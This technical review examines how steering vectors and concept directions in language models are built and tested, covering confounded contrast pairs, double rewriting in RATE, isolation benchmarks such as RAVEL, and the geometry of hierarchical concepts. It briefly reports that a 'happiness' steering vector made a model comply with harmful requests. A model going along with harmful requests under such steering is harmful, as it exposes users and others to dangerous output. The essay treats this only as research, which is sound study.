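The easiest way to get the two sides of a contrast is to take them from two existing datasets. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared this with a more careful design. They studied why models decline to answer, which may be because a question is ambiguous, because it concerns something the model doesn't know, or because the answer may be harmful. Earlier work had taken harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another, so any difference in topic or style between the datasets could end up in the direction.

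Itai and colleagues instead had a language model, Kimi-K3, build pairs that share a template and differ only in one part of it, called a slot:

| Reason to decline | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
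| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

They computed one direction per reason from 64 template pairs, and another from 64 pairs drawn from separate datasets. They then steered Qwen3-4B on 128 new pairs per reason, while a second model judged whether each response declined to answer. For all three reasons, the template directions changed the rate of declining more than the directions from separate datasets did. Random directions had no systematic effect.

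This comparison somewhat favours the template directions, because the test questions came from the same templating procedure. A stronger effect also doesn't prove that a direction is purer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, offer more direct evidence about confounds, because they deliberately introduced one. For ten concepts, they built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. From each dataset, they took the average vector for the target concept and subtracted the overall average across concepts.

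With the lopsided data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. Since the researchers had changed only the mix of examples, the drop is good evidence that a topic confound can make a steering vector much less effective.

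That repair requires knowing the topic of each example, but Xenos and colleagues also propose one that doesn't. This second repair keeps only the part of the vector in directions where the target concept's activations spread out more than those of other concepts. It reached 0.543, but it needs examples of other concepts that vary in the same unwanted ways.

### An age direction that changes gender

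A language model that writes the prompts can introduce a confound. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by adding a vector to the output of the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. To get an age direction, they asked a language model for contrasting prompts. When the prompts also differed in gender, as in "a young woman" and "an old man", the resulting direction changed both the age and the gender of the person in the picture.

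This is the same problem as with the nurses and engineers. To fix it, Ekin and Gandelsman asked for balanced prompts, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaged only the vectors of the tokens for "young" and "old" instead of those of the whole prompt. In their example images, the new direction changed age with less effect on gender. But they show the two changes only together and give no error rate, so we can't tell how much each change contributed or how often the fix works.

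As with gender and occupation, neither change removes associations that the encoder has learned. Using only the vector for "young" also doesn't fully isolate that word, because in encoders where each token's vector depends on the words on both sides, the vector for "young" in "a young woman" can contain information about "woman".

### Answer labels instead of reasoning

Researchers also compute vectors from a model's own successes and failures, hoping to capture good reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows how such a vector can capture an answer label instead. Yuan and Vlachos gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a premise and a second statement, and asked whether the premise implies the statement ("entailment") or rules it out ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies that Bob is a friend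 of Alice, and "Alice is married to Bob" rules out the statement that Alice is married to herself.

The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the questions with that answer and wrong on all 4,957 questions whose answer was "contradiction". Subtracting the average vector for failures from the average for successes therefore also captured the difference between the two labels.

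At first the vector seemed to repair the model. When Yuan and Vlachos added it only on contradiction questions, accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%. They then added it on 500 entailment questions, and accuracy there fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false answers of "contradiction". (The sign of the effect is puzzling, since successes minus failures ought to point towards "entailment".)

Further tests suggest that the vector acted only on the label. Adding a constant to the label's score gave the same accuracies as the vector, both on the original questions and on three other reasoning tests. The vector had its full effect when added only at the token where the model states its answer, and no effect when added only during the written reasoning before the answer. The problem also occurred with a vector built from failures on MNLI, a collection of less artificial sentences. That vector lowered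 accuracy to 35.4% on a kind of question that the model had answered with at least 95% accuracy.

The obvious remedy would be to make each label equally common among the successes and the failures, as researchers can do with the letters "A" and "B" in multiple-choice questions. This was impossible here because the model answered no contradictions correctly. The label and the outcome were therefore inseparable, as gender and occupation would be if every nurse were a woman.

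### Matched stories and their vocabulary

*From Stories to Features* matches its pairs more thoroughly. Given a one-sentence description of a contrast, such as admitting an error versus hiding it, a language model invents a setting and characters, then writes a story for each side, with instructions to keep everything else the same. The researchers did this for 1,036 contrasts in five languages and ten genres, producing 1,000 stories on each side of every contrast.

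Even so, vocabulary alone is nearly always enough to identify which side of a contrast a story is on. The researchers represented each English story by its words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in many stories. They computed the difference in means between the two sides from four fifths of the stories and used it to score the rest. The median AUC over the 1,036 contrasts was 0.986, and leaving out 107 function words such as "the" lowered it only to 0.984. Truthfulness versus lying was among the hardest contrasts, at 0.834, perhaps because liars and honest people use much the same words.

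Some of these vocabulary differences are part of the concept. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Because apologizing is a normal part of admitting an error, a counterfactual pair should not hold this difference fixed. Other differences look accidental. "This isn't" appears in 52 of 200 stories about deliberately hiding a secret message and in only 1 of 200 about harmless obfuscation, which may just be a quirk of the models that wrote the stories.

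The test described earlier, which replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of the self-preservation stories, covered ten contrasts. Eight of the ten recomputed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were universalism, at 0.91, and a contrast about utilitarian arguments, at 0.78 (an angle of 39°). Replacing 60 other words left the similarity at 0.98 or higher.

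Most of these directions therefore persist when their most telling words are removed. But ten is a small sample of the 1,036 contrasts, and the remaining words may still be enough to distinguish the two sides.

The choice of language model made a larger difference. Two models each wrote half of the stories. Vectors from two random halves of the combined stories had a median cosine similarity above 0.99, but the similarity between vectors from each model's stories was about 0.87, an angle of 30°. A habit that a model shows on both sides would cancel out, so the models must differ in how they write one side relative to the other.

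We can estimate the size of this effect if we assume that each model adds its own independent component, orthogonal to a shared direction. A similarity of 0.87 then means that the added component is about √(1/0.87 − 1) ≈ 0.39 times as long as the shared part. Combining both models' stories reduces this ratio to 0.39/√2 ≈ 0.27. Using more models would reduce it further, but would not remove habits they all share.

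### Rewriting as an imperfect intervention

A language model can create a pair by changing one property of an existing text, instead of writing both texts from scratch. Editing is closer to an intervention, since the original supplies everything that should stay the same. But language models usually change more than they are told to.

In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model paraphrased 685 pieces of bad medical advice. A second model judged the paraphrases to be about as bad as the originals, with average scores of 82.9 and 81.6. But when the researchers read some of the paraphrases, they found that "often considered harmless" had become "completely safe". An average score can stay almost the same while individual claims become stronger or weaker.

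*VoirDire* (2026) treats such errors mathematically. It uses rewrites to find which irrelevant features of a text influence a language model acting as a judge. A rewrite should change one irrelevant feature, but it may also change the quality the judge is supposed to assess, or something else. The paper adds a term for each kind of error and proves that, if these errors are small enough, the error in the estimated directions is at most proportional to their size.

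### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make some of these errors cancel. It studies reward models, which score responses and help train language models to give better ones. It estimates how much the score would change if only one property *W* of a response changed. This effect is the average of *R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0)), where *R* is the score and *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are a counterfactual pair of responses.

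The simplest method is to have GPT-4o rewrite each response so that *W* changes, and compare the scores before and after. The trouble is that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos too. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the rewrite, changing *W* back, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Here is one of their film reviews, where *W* is whether the review starts with a vowel:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
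|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel seems to lower a review's score by 2 points when we compare the original with the rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites instead suggests that it has no effect, which is far more plausible.

The proof that this works divides the rest of a response into properties *Z* that rewriting never changes, such as its topic, and properties ξ that it may change, such as its grammar. It needs two assumptions. Each rewrite must replace ξ with a random draw from the same distribution, whichever way it changes *W*. The score must also be a sum, *R*₁(*W*, *Z*) + *R*₂(ξ), so that typos cost the same whatever the value of *W*. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

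[*R*₁(1, *Z*) + E *R*₂(ξ)] − [*R*₁(0, *Z*) + E *R*₂(ξ)] = *R*₁(1, *Z*) − *R*₁(0, *Z*)

where E stands for the average over random draws of ξ. The errors can be large, as long as they have the same average effect on both rewrites.

Real rewrites can violate the first assumption by correcting only some of the errors each time. Suppose typos lower a review's score by 2 points and each rewrite fixes 80% of those that remain. Typos then lower the first rewrite's score by 0.4 points and the second's by 0.08, so comparing the two rewrites gives an error of 0.32. That is still much smaller than the 1.6 from comparing the original with the first rewrite.

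Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite are more serious. Two of Reber and colleagues' examples, in which GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a response, show the difference:

| Original response | Score | First rewrite | Score | Score of second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what "task rabbit" means | 0.077 | Cheerfully explains what it is | 0.108 | 0.094 |
| Lists what a degree is able to do | 0.107 | Lists what it is unable to do | 0.039 | 0.109 |

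In the first case, GPT-4o's first rewrite answered a question that the original had not answered. The second rewrite kept that explanation, so its effect largely cancels, and the estimated effect of positive sentiment falls from 0.031 to 0.014. In the second case, the first rewrite reversed a factual claim along with the sentiment, and the second rewrite changed the claim back. The estimate is about 0.07 with or without the second rewrite, and it includes the effect of the false claim.

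Reber and colleagues tested their method in cases where they had good reason to expect no effect. In one test, they added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The estimated effect of the initial vowel on the score became increasingly negative, both when they compared average scores and when they compared originals with their rewrites. With the double rewrite, the estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and made longer reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The estimated effect of length changed substantially in the comparison of averages, drifted slightly with the single rewrite, and stayed near zero with the double rewrite.

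For several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Some of the reported bias towards long responses in reward models may therefore be an artefact of how it was measured. The double rewrite is also cheap, at roughly $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

RATE measures effects on scores rather than concept directions, but the same algebra works for a model's internal vectors if we replace *R* with *h*. A researcher would average *h* over the rewrites with *W* = 1 and over those with *W* = 0, then subtract the second average from the first. The sum would then have to hold for every entry of the vector, which is a much stronger assumption than requiring it for a single score.

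This correction could improve the template pairs of Itai and colleagues, because each pair consists of an existing question and one that Kimi-K3 edited. For example, the ambiguous questions are always the edited ones. The error is probably small, since the edits affect only one slot. In *From Stories to Features*, a language model writes both sides of each pair, so its general writing habits already cancel out.

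### Which pairs come close to an intervention?

Deleting "2006" from the question about *Casino Royale* comes closest to a counterfactual pair. The deletion makes the question ambiguous and leaves every other word the same, although it also makes the question slightly shorter. Replacing lock-picking with meal planning changes the topic as well as the harm. Itai and colleagues measured how far apart the two sides were at each layer, relative to the variation within each side. This ratio reached 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but showed no notable rise in the middle layers for ambiguity. Some of the clear separation for harm may therefore be due to topic.

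Matched stories are less like an intervention on a single text, but their variety of genres, languages and settings turns many confounds into noise. I would trust them more than pairs from separate datasets, especially if several language models wrote them. Sorting a model's answers into right and wrong isn't an intervention, because the researcher doesn't decide which questions the model answers correctly.

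Honesty can't be changed by a single clean edit. Suppose Ruth either fed the dog or forgot to, and then tells her father either that she did or that she didn't:

| | Says she fed the dog | Says she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fed the dog | Honest | Lie |
| Forgot | Lie | Honest |

To turn an honest story into a lie, we have to change either what Ruth did or what she says. A researcher can still balance the design by using all four stories, so that each action and each statement appears once among the honest stories and once among the lies. The difference in means is then

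½ [*h*(fed, says fed) + *h*(forgot, says didn't)] − ½ [*h*(fed, says didn't) + *h*(forgot, says fed)]

This is half the interaction term from the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If each of the model's vectors were just the sum of a part for what Ruth did and a part for what she says, the result would be zero, and this method would find no direction for honesty.

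## Whether moving along a direction leaves other concepts alone

Researchers still have to test a direction by using it, even if they chose the pairs carefully. Park and colleagues' theory predicts that adding a gender vector will make the output more feminine without changing any concept causally separable from gender.

The prediction takes two lines. Let λ̄_G be the steering vector for gender and γ̄_Z the direction of a separable concept such as capitalization. By the measurement theorem, the log-odds of a capitalized word over its lower-case twin are a positive scale α times the dot product of the context embedding with γ̄_Z. After we add *c* times the gender vector, they are

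α (λ(*x*) + *c* λ̄_G)·γ̄_Z

= α λ(*x*)·γ̄_Z + α *c* λ̄_G·γ̄_Z

For a separable concept, the last dot product is zero, so the log-odds do not depend on *c*. If we replace γ̄_Z with the gender direction, the dot product is positive, and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" increase linearly with *c*.

### "Queen" and "King"

Park and colleagues tested whether moving along one concept's direction changes other concepts in LLaMA-2, using the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". They had ChatGPT-4 write sentence openings that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the", and kept 15 of them. Adding the gender vector at strengths from 0 to 0.4 raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly constant. The capitalization vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" instead, with little change in those of "queen" over "king". A French ⇒ Spanish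 vector changed neither much.

The change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is *c* λ̄_G·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which does not contain λ(*x*), so it is the same in every context. The plots therefore contain one measurement per vector and word pair, repeated from 15 starting points. More evidence would require more sets of four words, not more contexts.

That measurement is also nearly the same as the one in the leave-one-out test. Because Park and colleagues compute the steering vector with their causal inner product, steering at strength 0.4 changes a pair's log-odds by 0.4 times its projection onto the gender direction. Random word pairs have projections with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so their log-odds would typically change by about 0.57. Most unrelated pairs would therefore change fairly little, as "King" and "king" did. The rise of "queen" is more informative, although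 "king" and "queen" may have been one of the 11 pairs that defined the direction.

Park and colleagues also list the most likely next words after "Long live the":

| Rank | No steering | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | king | Queen | queen | queen |
| 2 | King | queen | Queen | Queen |
| 3 | Queen | king | (underscore) | lady |
| 4 | queen | King | lady | woman |
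| 5 | (underscore) | (underscore) | king | women |

The gender vector has its intended effect, but it also affects capitalization. "Queen" is more likely than "queen" at strength 0.1 and less likely at 0.2. Under the theory, their relative odds should not change. The change may be tiny, since the words' ranks don't show their probabilities. The plots could not show this change because they compare only "King" with "king".

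In another context, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the vector changed the top word from "king" to "woman", with "queen" second. Park and colleagues note that the likely words still reflect the concept. But the feminine counterpart of "king" is "queen", not "woman", so the vector did more than replace each masculine word with its feminine counterpart.

### Words without a gender

The theorem covers only the relative odds of counterparts, while Park, Nief and colleagues also want neutral words to keep their probability. After "He is my", steering towards the feminine should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend".

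No fixed vector can raise the odds of "mother" over "father" and keep the probability of "friend" unchanged in every context. Suppose "father" has a probability of 60%, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%, and we want to multiply the odds of "mother" over "father" by 9. To keep "friend" at 30%, we need 28% for "father" and 42% for "mother", which multiplies the odds of "friend" over "father" by 2.1. If "father" starts at 10% and "mother" at 60%, those odds must be multiplied by 7.9 instead. A fixed vector can't do both, because it changes the odds of any two tokens by the same factor in every context.

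Park, Nief and colleagues therefore propose dual steering, which changes the context embedding by a different amount in each context. They average the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and shift that average in the direction of a probe for the concept. They then find the context embedding that produces the shifted average. They prove that, among all embeddings with the same probe reading, this one changes the output distribution least. If the distribution also factors into the concept and everything else, this embedding changes the off-target part least, though that part may still change.

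Their examples show that ordinary steering can have unintended effects. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered the continuation of a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from plain verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding the probe vector directly gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". In MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text, ordinary steering of "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog made a picture of a cat with a dog the best match at intermediate strengths.

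*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also compares the probabilities of non-target concepts with what the theorem predicts. Steering may not change the probability of concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector, but it can change the probability of concepts that the model represents together with the target.

### Four known concepts

A broader test needs several concepts with known values. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. The researchers could also set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science.

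They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, while varying this correlation. The language models did not change. By the usual measures, the features looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features.

Mueller and colleagues then steered. For each value, they chose the feature with the most influence on it, set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every value's log-odds. Selectivity is the size of the change in the target value, divided by the total size of the changes in the values of other concepts. These are the averages for three kinds of autoencoder:

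| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in other concepts add up to four times the change in the target. The four concepts have 11 values in total, and seven to nine of these belong to other concepts, depending on the target. On average, each unrelated value therefore moved about half as much as the target. A few features had much better selectivity, above 1.

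Raising the correlation in the autoencoder's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference in most rows, so correlation was evidently not the main cause of the interference. Part of the interference could come from the size of the push. A push of five times a feature's maximum may take the model into states that no text produces, and a smaller one might be more selective. The sentences were also artificial, and the models were small.

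Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of each feature's effect alone, with an *R*² of 0.93 to 1.00 (1 means the sum predicts perfectly). They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces but still interfere with other concepts. The interference is well supported, but the additivity is weak evidence of separate subspaces, because if the rest of the network responds linearly, the effects of any two added vectors will sum, even when both point in the same direction.

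### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, avoided extreme pushes by copying values from real inputs. Suppose LLaMA-2 is completing "Paris is in the continent of". A researcher replaces the part of its internal vector that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", the replaced part affects which continent the model gives. The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

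The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes each. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes its new value, and the Isolate score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. Changing nothing gives 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolate, while replacing an entity's whole representation gives about 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolate. Both interventions have a Disentangle score of about 0.5, so a method has to score above 0.5 to show any disentangling.

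Some attributes in RAVEL cannot vary independently. A city's country determines its continent, so a city in Japan cannot be in Europe. Latitude and longitude are much closer to independent. Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may not be fully separable inside a model. In that case, no method could score 1 on both measures.

The best method in the comparison was trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. Each method was tested on either entities or prompt templates held out from its training, so the result reflects more than memorized examples. But the test used the same attributes that the best method had learned to preserve, so a part of the vector that passes the test for "continent" might still change what the model says about an untested attribute, such as a city's climate.

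### Taking a steering vector apart

When a vector changes several things, researchers can try to split it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier cases in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

The medical vector is the difference between the mean activations for answers to medical questions and for answers to general instructions. A small sparse autoencoder, trained on the differences between each medical activation and the most similar general one, provides 16 components as candidate parts of this vector. Language models described how each component changed the output and helped select the useful ones. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the four selected components were about cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease.

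For 128 new instructions, a language model then named the most prominent thing that steering had added to each response. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of these descriptions. The medical vectors scored 0.14 to 0.21 in two models, and their components averaged 0.33 to 0.46. In a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe responses, the original vector scored higher than its components in one of four cases (0.50 versus 0.44), apparently because it was mostly about cyberattacks. They found that selecting the components accounted for some of the improvement.

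This is good evidence that the original vectors were mixtures. It is weaker evidence that each component isolates a single concept, because a component that always both adds disease terms and makes the tone more formal would also score well. Asking only for the most prominent change also misses smaller side effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the components have distinguishable effects on behaviour, not that the components are orthogonal.

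Measuring a vector's effect on many concepts can show that it moves others more than its own. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. On prompts unrelated to those concepts, a vector moved its own concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 of 53 in the smaller one. The study then steered texts about one concept with the vector of a broader "parent" concept and measured the effect on 136 concepts. The parent's median rank was 17th to 48th, so many other concepts typically moved more than the parent did.

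Strongly subtracting the parent's vector raised the readings of all the concepts, including the parent's, which should have fallen. The parent ranked 62nd to 68th, about where a concept picked at random would rank.

### Why a near-zero cosine proves little

Checking whether two directions are orthogonal is much easier than running such tests, but even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. In *d* dimensions, their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, so about 95% of random pairs are between 88° and 92° apart. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7° between random subspaces in a space of similar size.

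The causal inner product makes near-orthogonality even easier to get because it rescales the token vectors, a step known as whitening. In 2024, critics argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this effect explains much of the geometry Park and colleagues reported. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented set of categories would then fit the theory. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but the critics still expect most concept vectors to be nearly orthogonal.

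The critics tested this on a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues about categories such as mammals within animals. In Gemma-2B, categories made of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", had the same geometry. Animal categories also had it when the critics replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Joy and sadness looked nearly orthogonal too, though one might expect them to be opposites.

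The follow-up paper replies that joy and sadness need not be opposites, because some contexts make words for both more likely. It also adds controls. Under its theory, the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". When a random vector replaced "animal", the cosine was not zero, so the paper concludes that high dimensionality alone cannot explain the result. Lee and colleagues answer that this contrast is largely trivial. A random vector *r* is nearly orthogonal to "mammal", so the dot product of "mammal" minus *r* with *r* is about −*r*·*r*, which cannot be zero. If *r* and the "mammal" vector are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71.

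Another of the authors' controls is more convincing. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the orthogonality survived because the list of animals still contained every word on the list of mammals. When they estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. For it to remain, the mammal vector must have a component along the animal vector that is nearly as long as the animal vector itself, which would not happen with random vectors.

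This supports the claim about hierarchies, but it doesn't settle the original claim that the directions for separable concepts, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. Park and colleagues also pointed to pairs of concepts whose directions were not orthogonal, such as different verb endings. That overlap may also come partly from how the directions are calculated. Even if every token had a random vector of the same length, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would have a cosine of about 0.5, because both subtract the same vector. "Accept" is on both of the word lists used for these directions. Estimating each direction from different verbs would remove this effect.

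A small cosine doesn't guarantee a small effect, either. The whitened difference between two random words in LLaMA-2 is about 90 units long. If that difference has a cosine of 0.05 with the gender direction, steering at strength 0.4 changes the log-odds of the two words by about 1.8 and their odds by a factor of about 6.

Comparing two steering vectors may also be the wrong test. Suppose the vectors for gender and formality are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but later layers read formality as the sum of both entries. The vectors are orthogonal, yet adding either one raises formality by the same amount. A steering vector's effect on another concept depends on its dot product with the direction that the model uses to read that concept. Park and colleagues' theory concerns this product, but only at the last layer.

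### Evidence that would show isolation

A convincing test would start with a list of off-target concepts, fixed before anyone computes the steering vector. For gender, the list might include language, capitalization, number, age, occupation and formality. It should include the concepts the vector is most likely to change, such as occupation, as well as concepts that almost any vector would leave alone.

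For each concept on the list, the researchers would report the size of its change next to the change in gender. If adding a vector multiplies the odds of a feminine word by 10 and the odds of a capital letter by 1.02, it isolates gender from capitalization well enough for most purposes. Reporting only "no significant change" is less useful, because a test with few examples can miss a large effect. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much change to expect regardless of direction.

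The test also needs material that wasn't used to find the direction. At earlier layers, this means new contexts, because a vector's effect there can depend on the text. Adding a vector at the last layer changes the log-odds between two words by the same amount in every context, so the test there needs new words instead. A researcher can check the whole vocabulary at that layer without running the model on any text, because adding *c* λ̄_G changes the score of each token *y* by *c* λ̄_G·γ(*y*). Sorting LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens by that number would show which words a gender vector favours besides the feminine ones.

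## How far natural concepts can be separated

A vector may be able to change only a few natural concepts in isolation. Many concepts constrain each other. For example, a word can't refer to a mammal without referring to an animal. Many others combine freely but interact, as sex and species do in deer, whose males grow antlers. The conclusion follows if most pairs of concepts do one or the other.

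The original definition requires a steering vector to make its target concept more likely without changing any concept that is causally separable from it. If nothing were separable from "mammal", any vector that made mammals more likely would satisfy the definition. Constraints between concepts therefore don't prevent a concept from having a direction, but they leave the direction poorly determined, and it may not represent a change in that concept alone. Interaction between concepts can rule out exact directions, because two separable concepts can both have them only if the interaction term for their four words is zero.

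### Every mammal is an animal

A dog is both a mammal and an animal, a sparrow is an animal but not a mammal, and a table is neither, but nothing is a mammal without being an animal. In a strict tree of categories, every pair has a missing combination like this. If one category contains the other, nothing belongs only to the smaller one, and if neither contains the other, as with mammals and birds, nothing belongs to both. So no two categories in such a tree are causally separable.

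Separable concepts come from properties that cut across the branches of a taxonomy. For example, mammal versus bird and living in a house versus living in water combine in all four ways, since a dog is a mammal that lives in a house, a whale is a mammal that lives in water, and "parrot" and "penguin" are the corresponding birds. The first premise is therefore true of taxonomies, but gender, language and tense are not branches of a taxonomy.

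*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up paper discussed in the previous section, extended the framework to categories. In that paper, one category is subordinate to another if all its words also belong to the other. A contrast such as mammal versus bird is subordinate to "animal" because both categories are. A vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely without changing concepts that are separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

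This requirement means every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that other words have a dot product of zero with it, and scale the vector so that its squared length equals the animal words' shared dot product. From this they prove the earlier result that the animal vector is orthogonal to the mammal vector minus the animal vector.

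Suppose that mammal words are at (2, 2), bird words at (2, −2) and all other words at (0, 0). The theory then gives these vectors:

| Vector added to the context | Change in mammal scores | Change in bird scores | Change in other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, (2, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Mammal, (2, 2) | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal minus bird, (0, 4) | +8 | −8 | 0 |

The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (0, 2), which is orthogonal to (2, 0), as the theorem requires. Adding the mammal vector also makes animals more likely, and the definition allows this because "animal" is neither separable from "mammal" nor subordinate to it.

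Even steering from birds to mammals can change the probability of an animal. Suppose mammals and birds each start at 20%. If a shorter vector in the same direction triples the weight of mammals and divides that of birds by three, the probability of an animal rises from 40% to 53%. Under the extended definition, therefore, changes at the top of a hierarchy don't affect the lower levels, but changes at the lower levels can still affect the top.

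Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B by building vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. For nouns, vectors estimated from 70% of a category's words also distinguished the remaining 30% from random words. They then added vectors for three broad contrasts and measured the change in log-odds for pairs of words, both in the broad contrast and in a narrower one below it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across word pairs.

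| Vector added | Change in its own log-odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts barely changed on average, which rules out a systematic preference for reptiles, but individual word pairs changed substantially. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a particular reptile over a particular mammal by about 3.4. The spread for random word pairs would be about 1.4 under this inner product, so the plant ⇒ animal vector affects mammals and reptiles much as it would affect unrelated words.

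### The same geometry from neighbouring words

A hierarchy in the vectors could come from word co-occurrence, a simpler source than a model's knowledge of categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. In word2vec, the family of methods that includes skip-gram, the dot product of two word vectors roughly reflects how strongly the words co-occur.

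An invented example shows how orthogonality can follow. Suppose "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each have a dot product of 2 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their branch, and 0.1 with each word in the other branch. The dot product of the animal–plant difference with the bird–fish difference is

("bird" + "fish" − "flower" − "tree")·("bird" − "fish") = (2 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 2) − (0.1 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0

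The two differences are orthogonal because birds and fish are equally associated with plants. If "bird" occurred near "tree" more often, so that their dot product was 0.3, the total would be −0.2 and the angle about 92°. We should therefore expect such differences to be nearly orthogonal in a roughly symmetrical tree of concepts, and exactly orthogonal only by coincidence.

Nava and Wyart also predict that broad splits, such as plants versus animals, account for more of the variation than finer ones, such as birds versus fish. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, across many small trees sampled from WordNet, and the match was much closer than for shuffled words.

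They then repeated the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues on artificial vectors built only from a curve relating co-occurrence to distance in the tree. The child-minus-parent differences were again close to orthogonal to the parent, but not exactly orthogonal, even though these vectors contained no noise.

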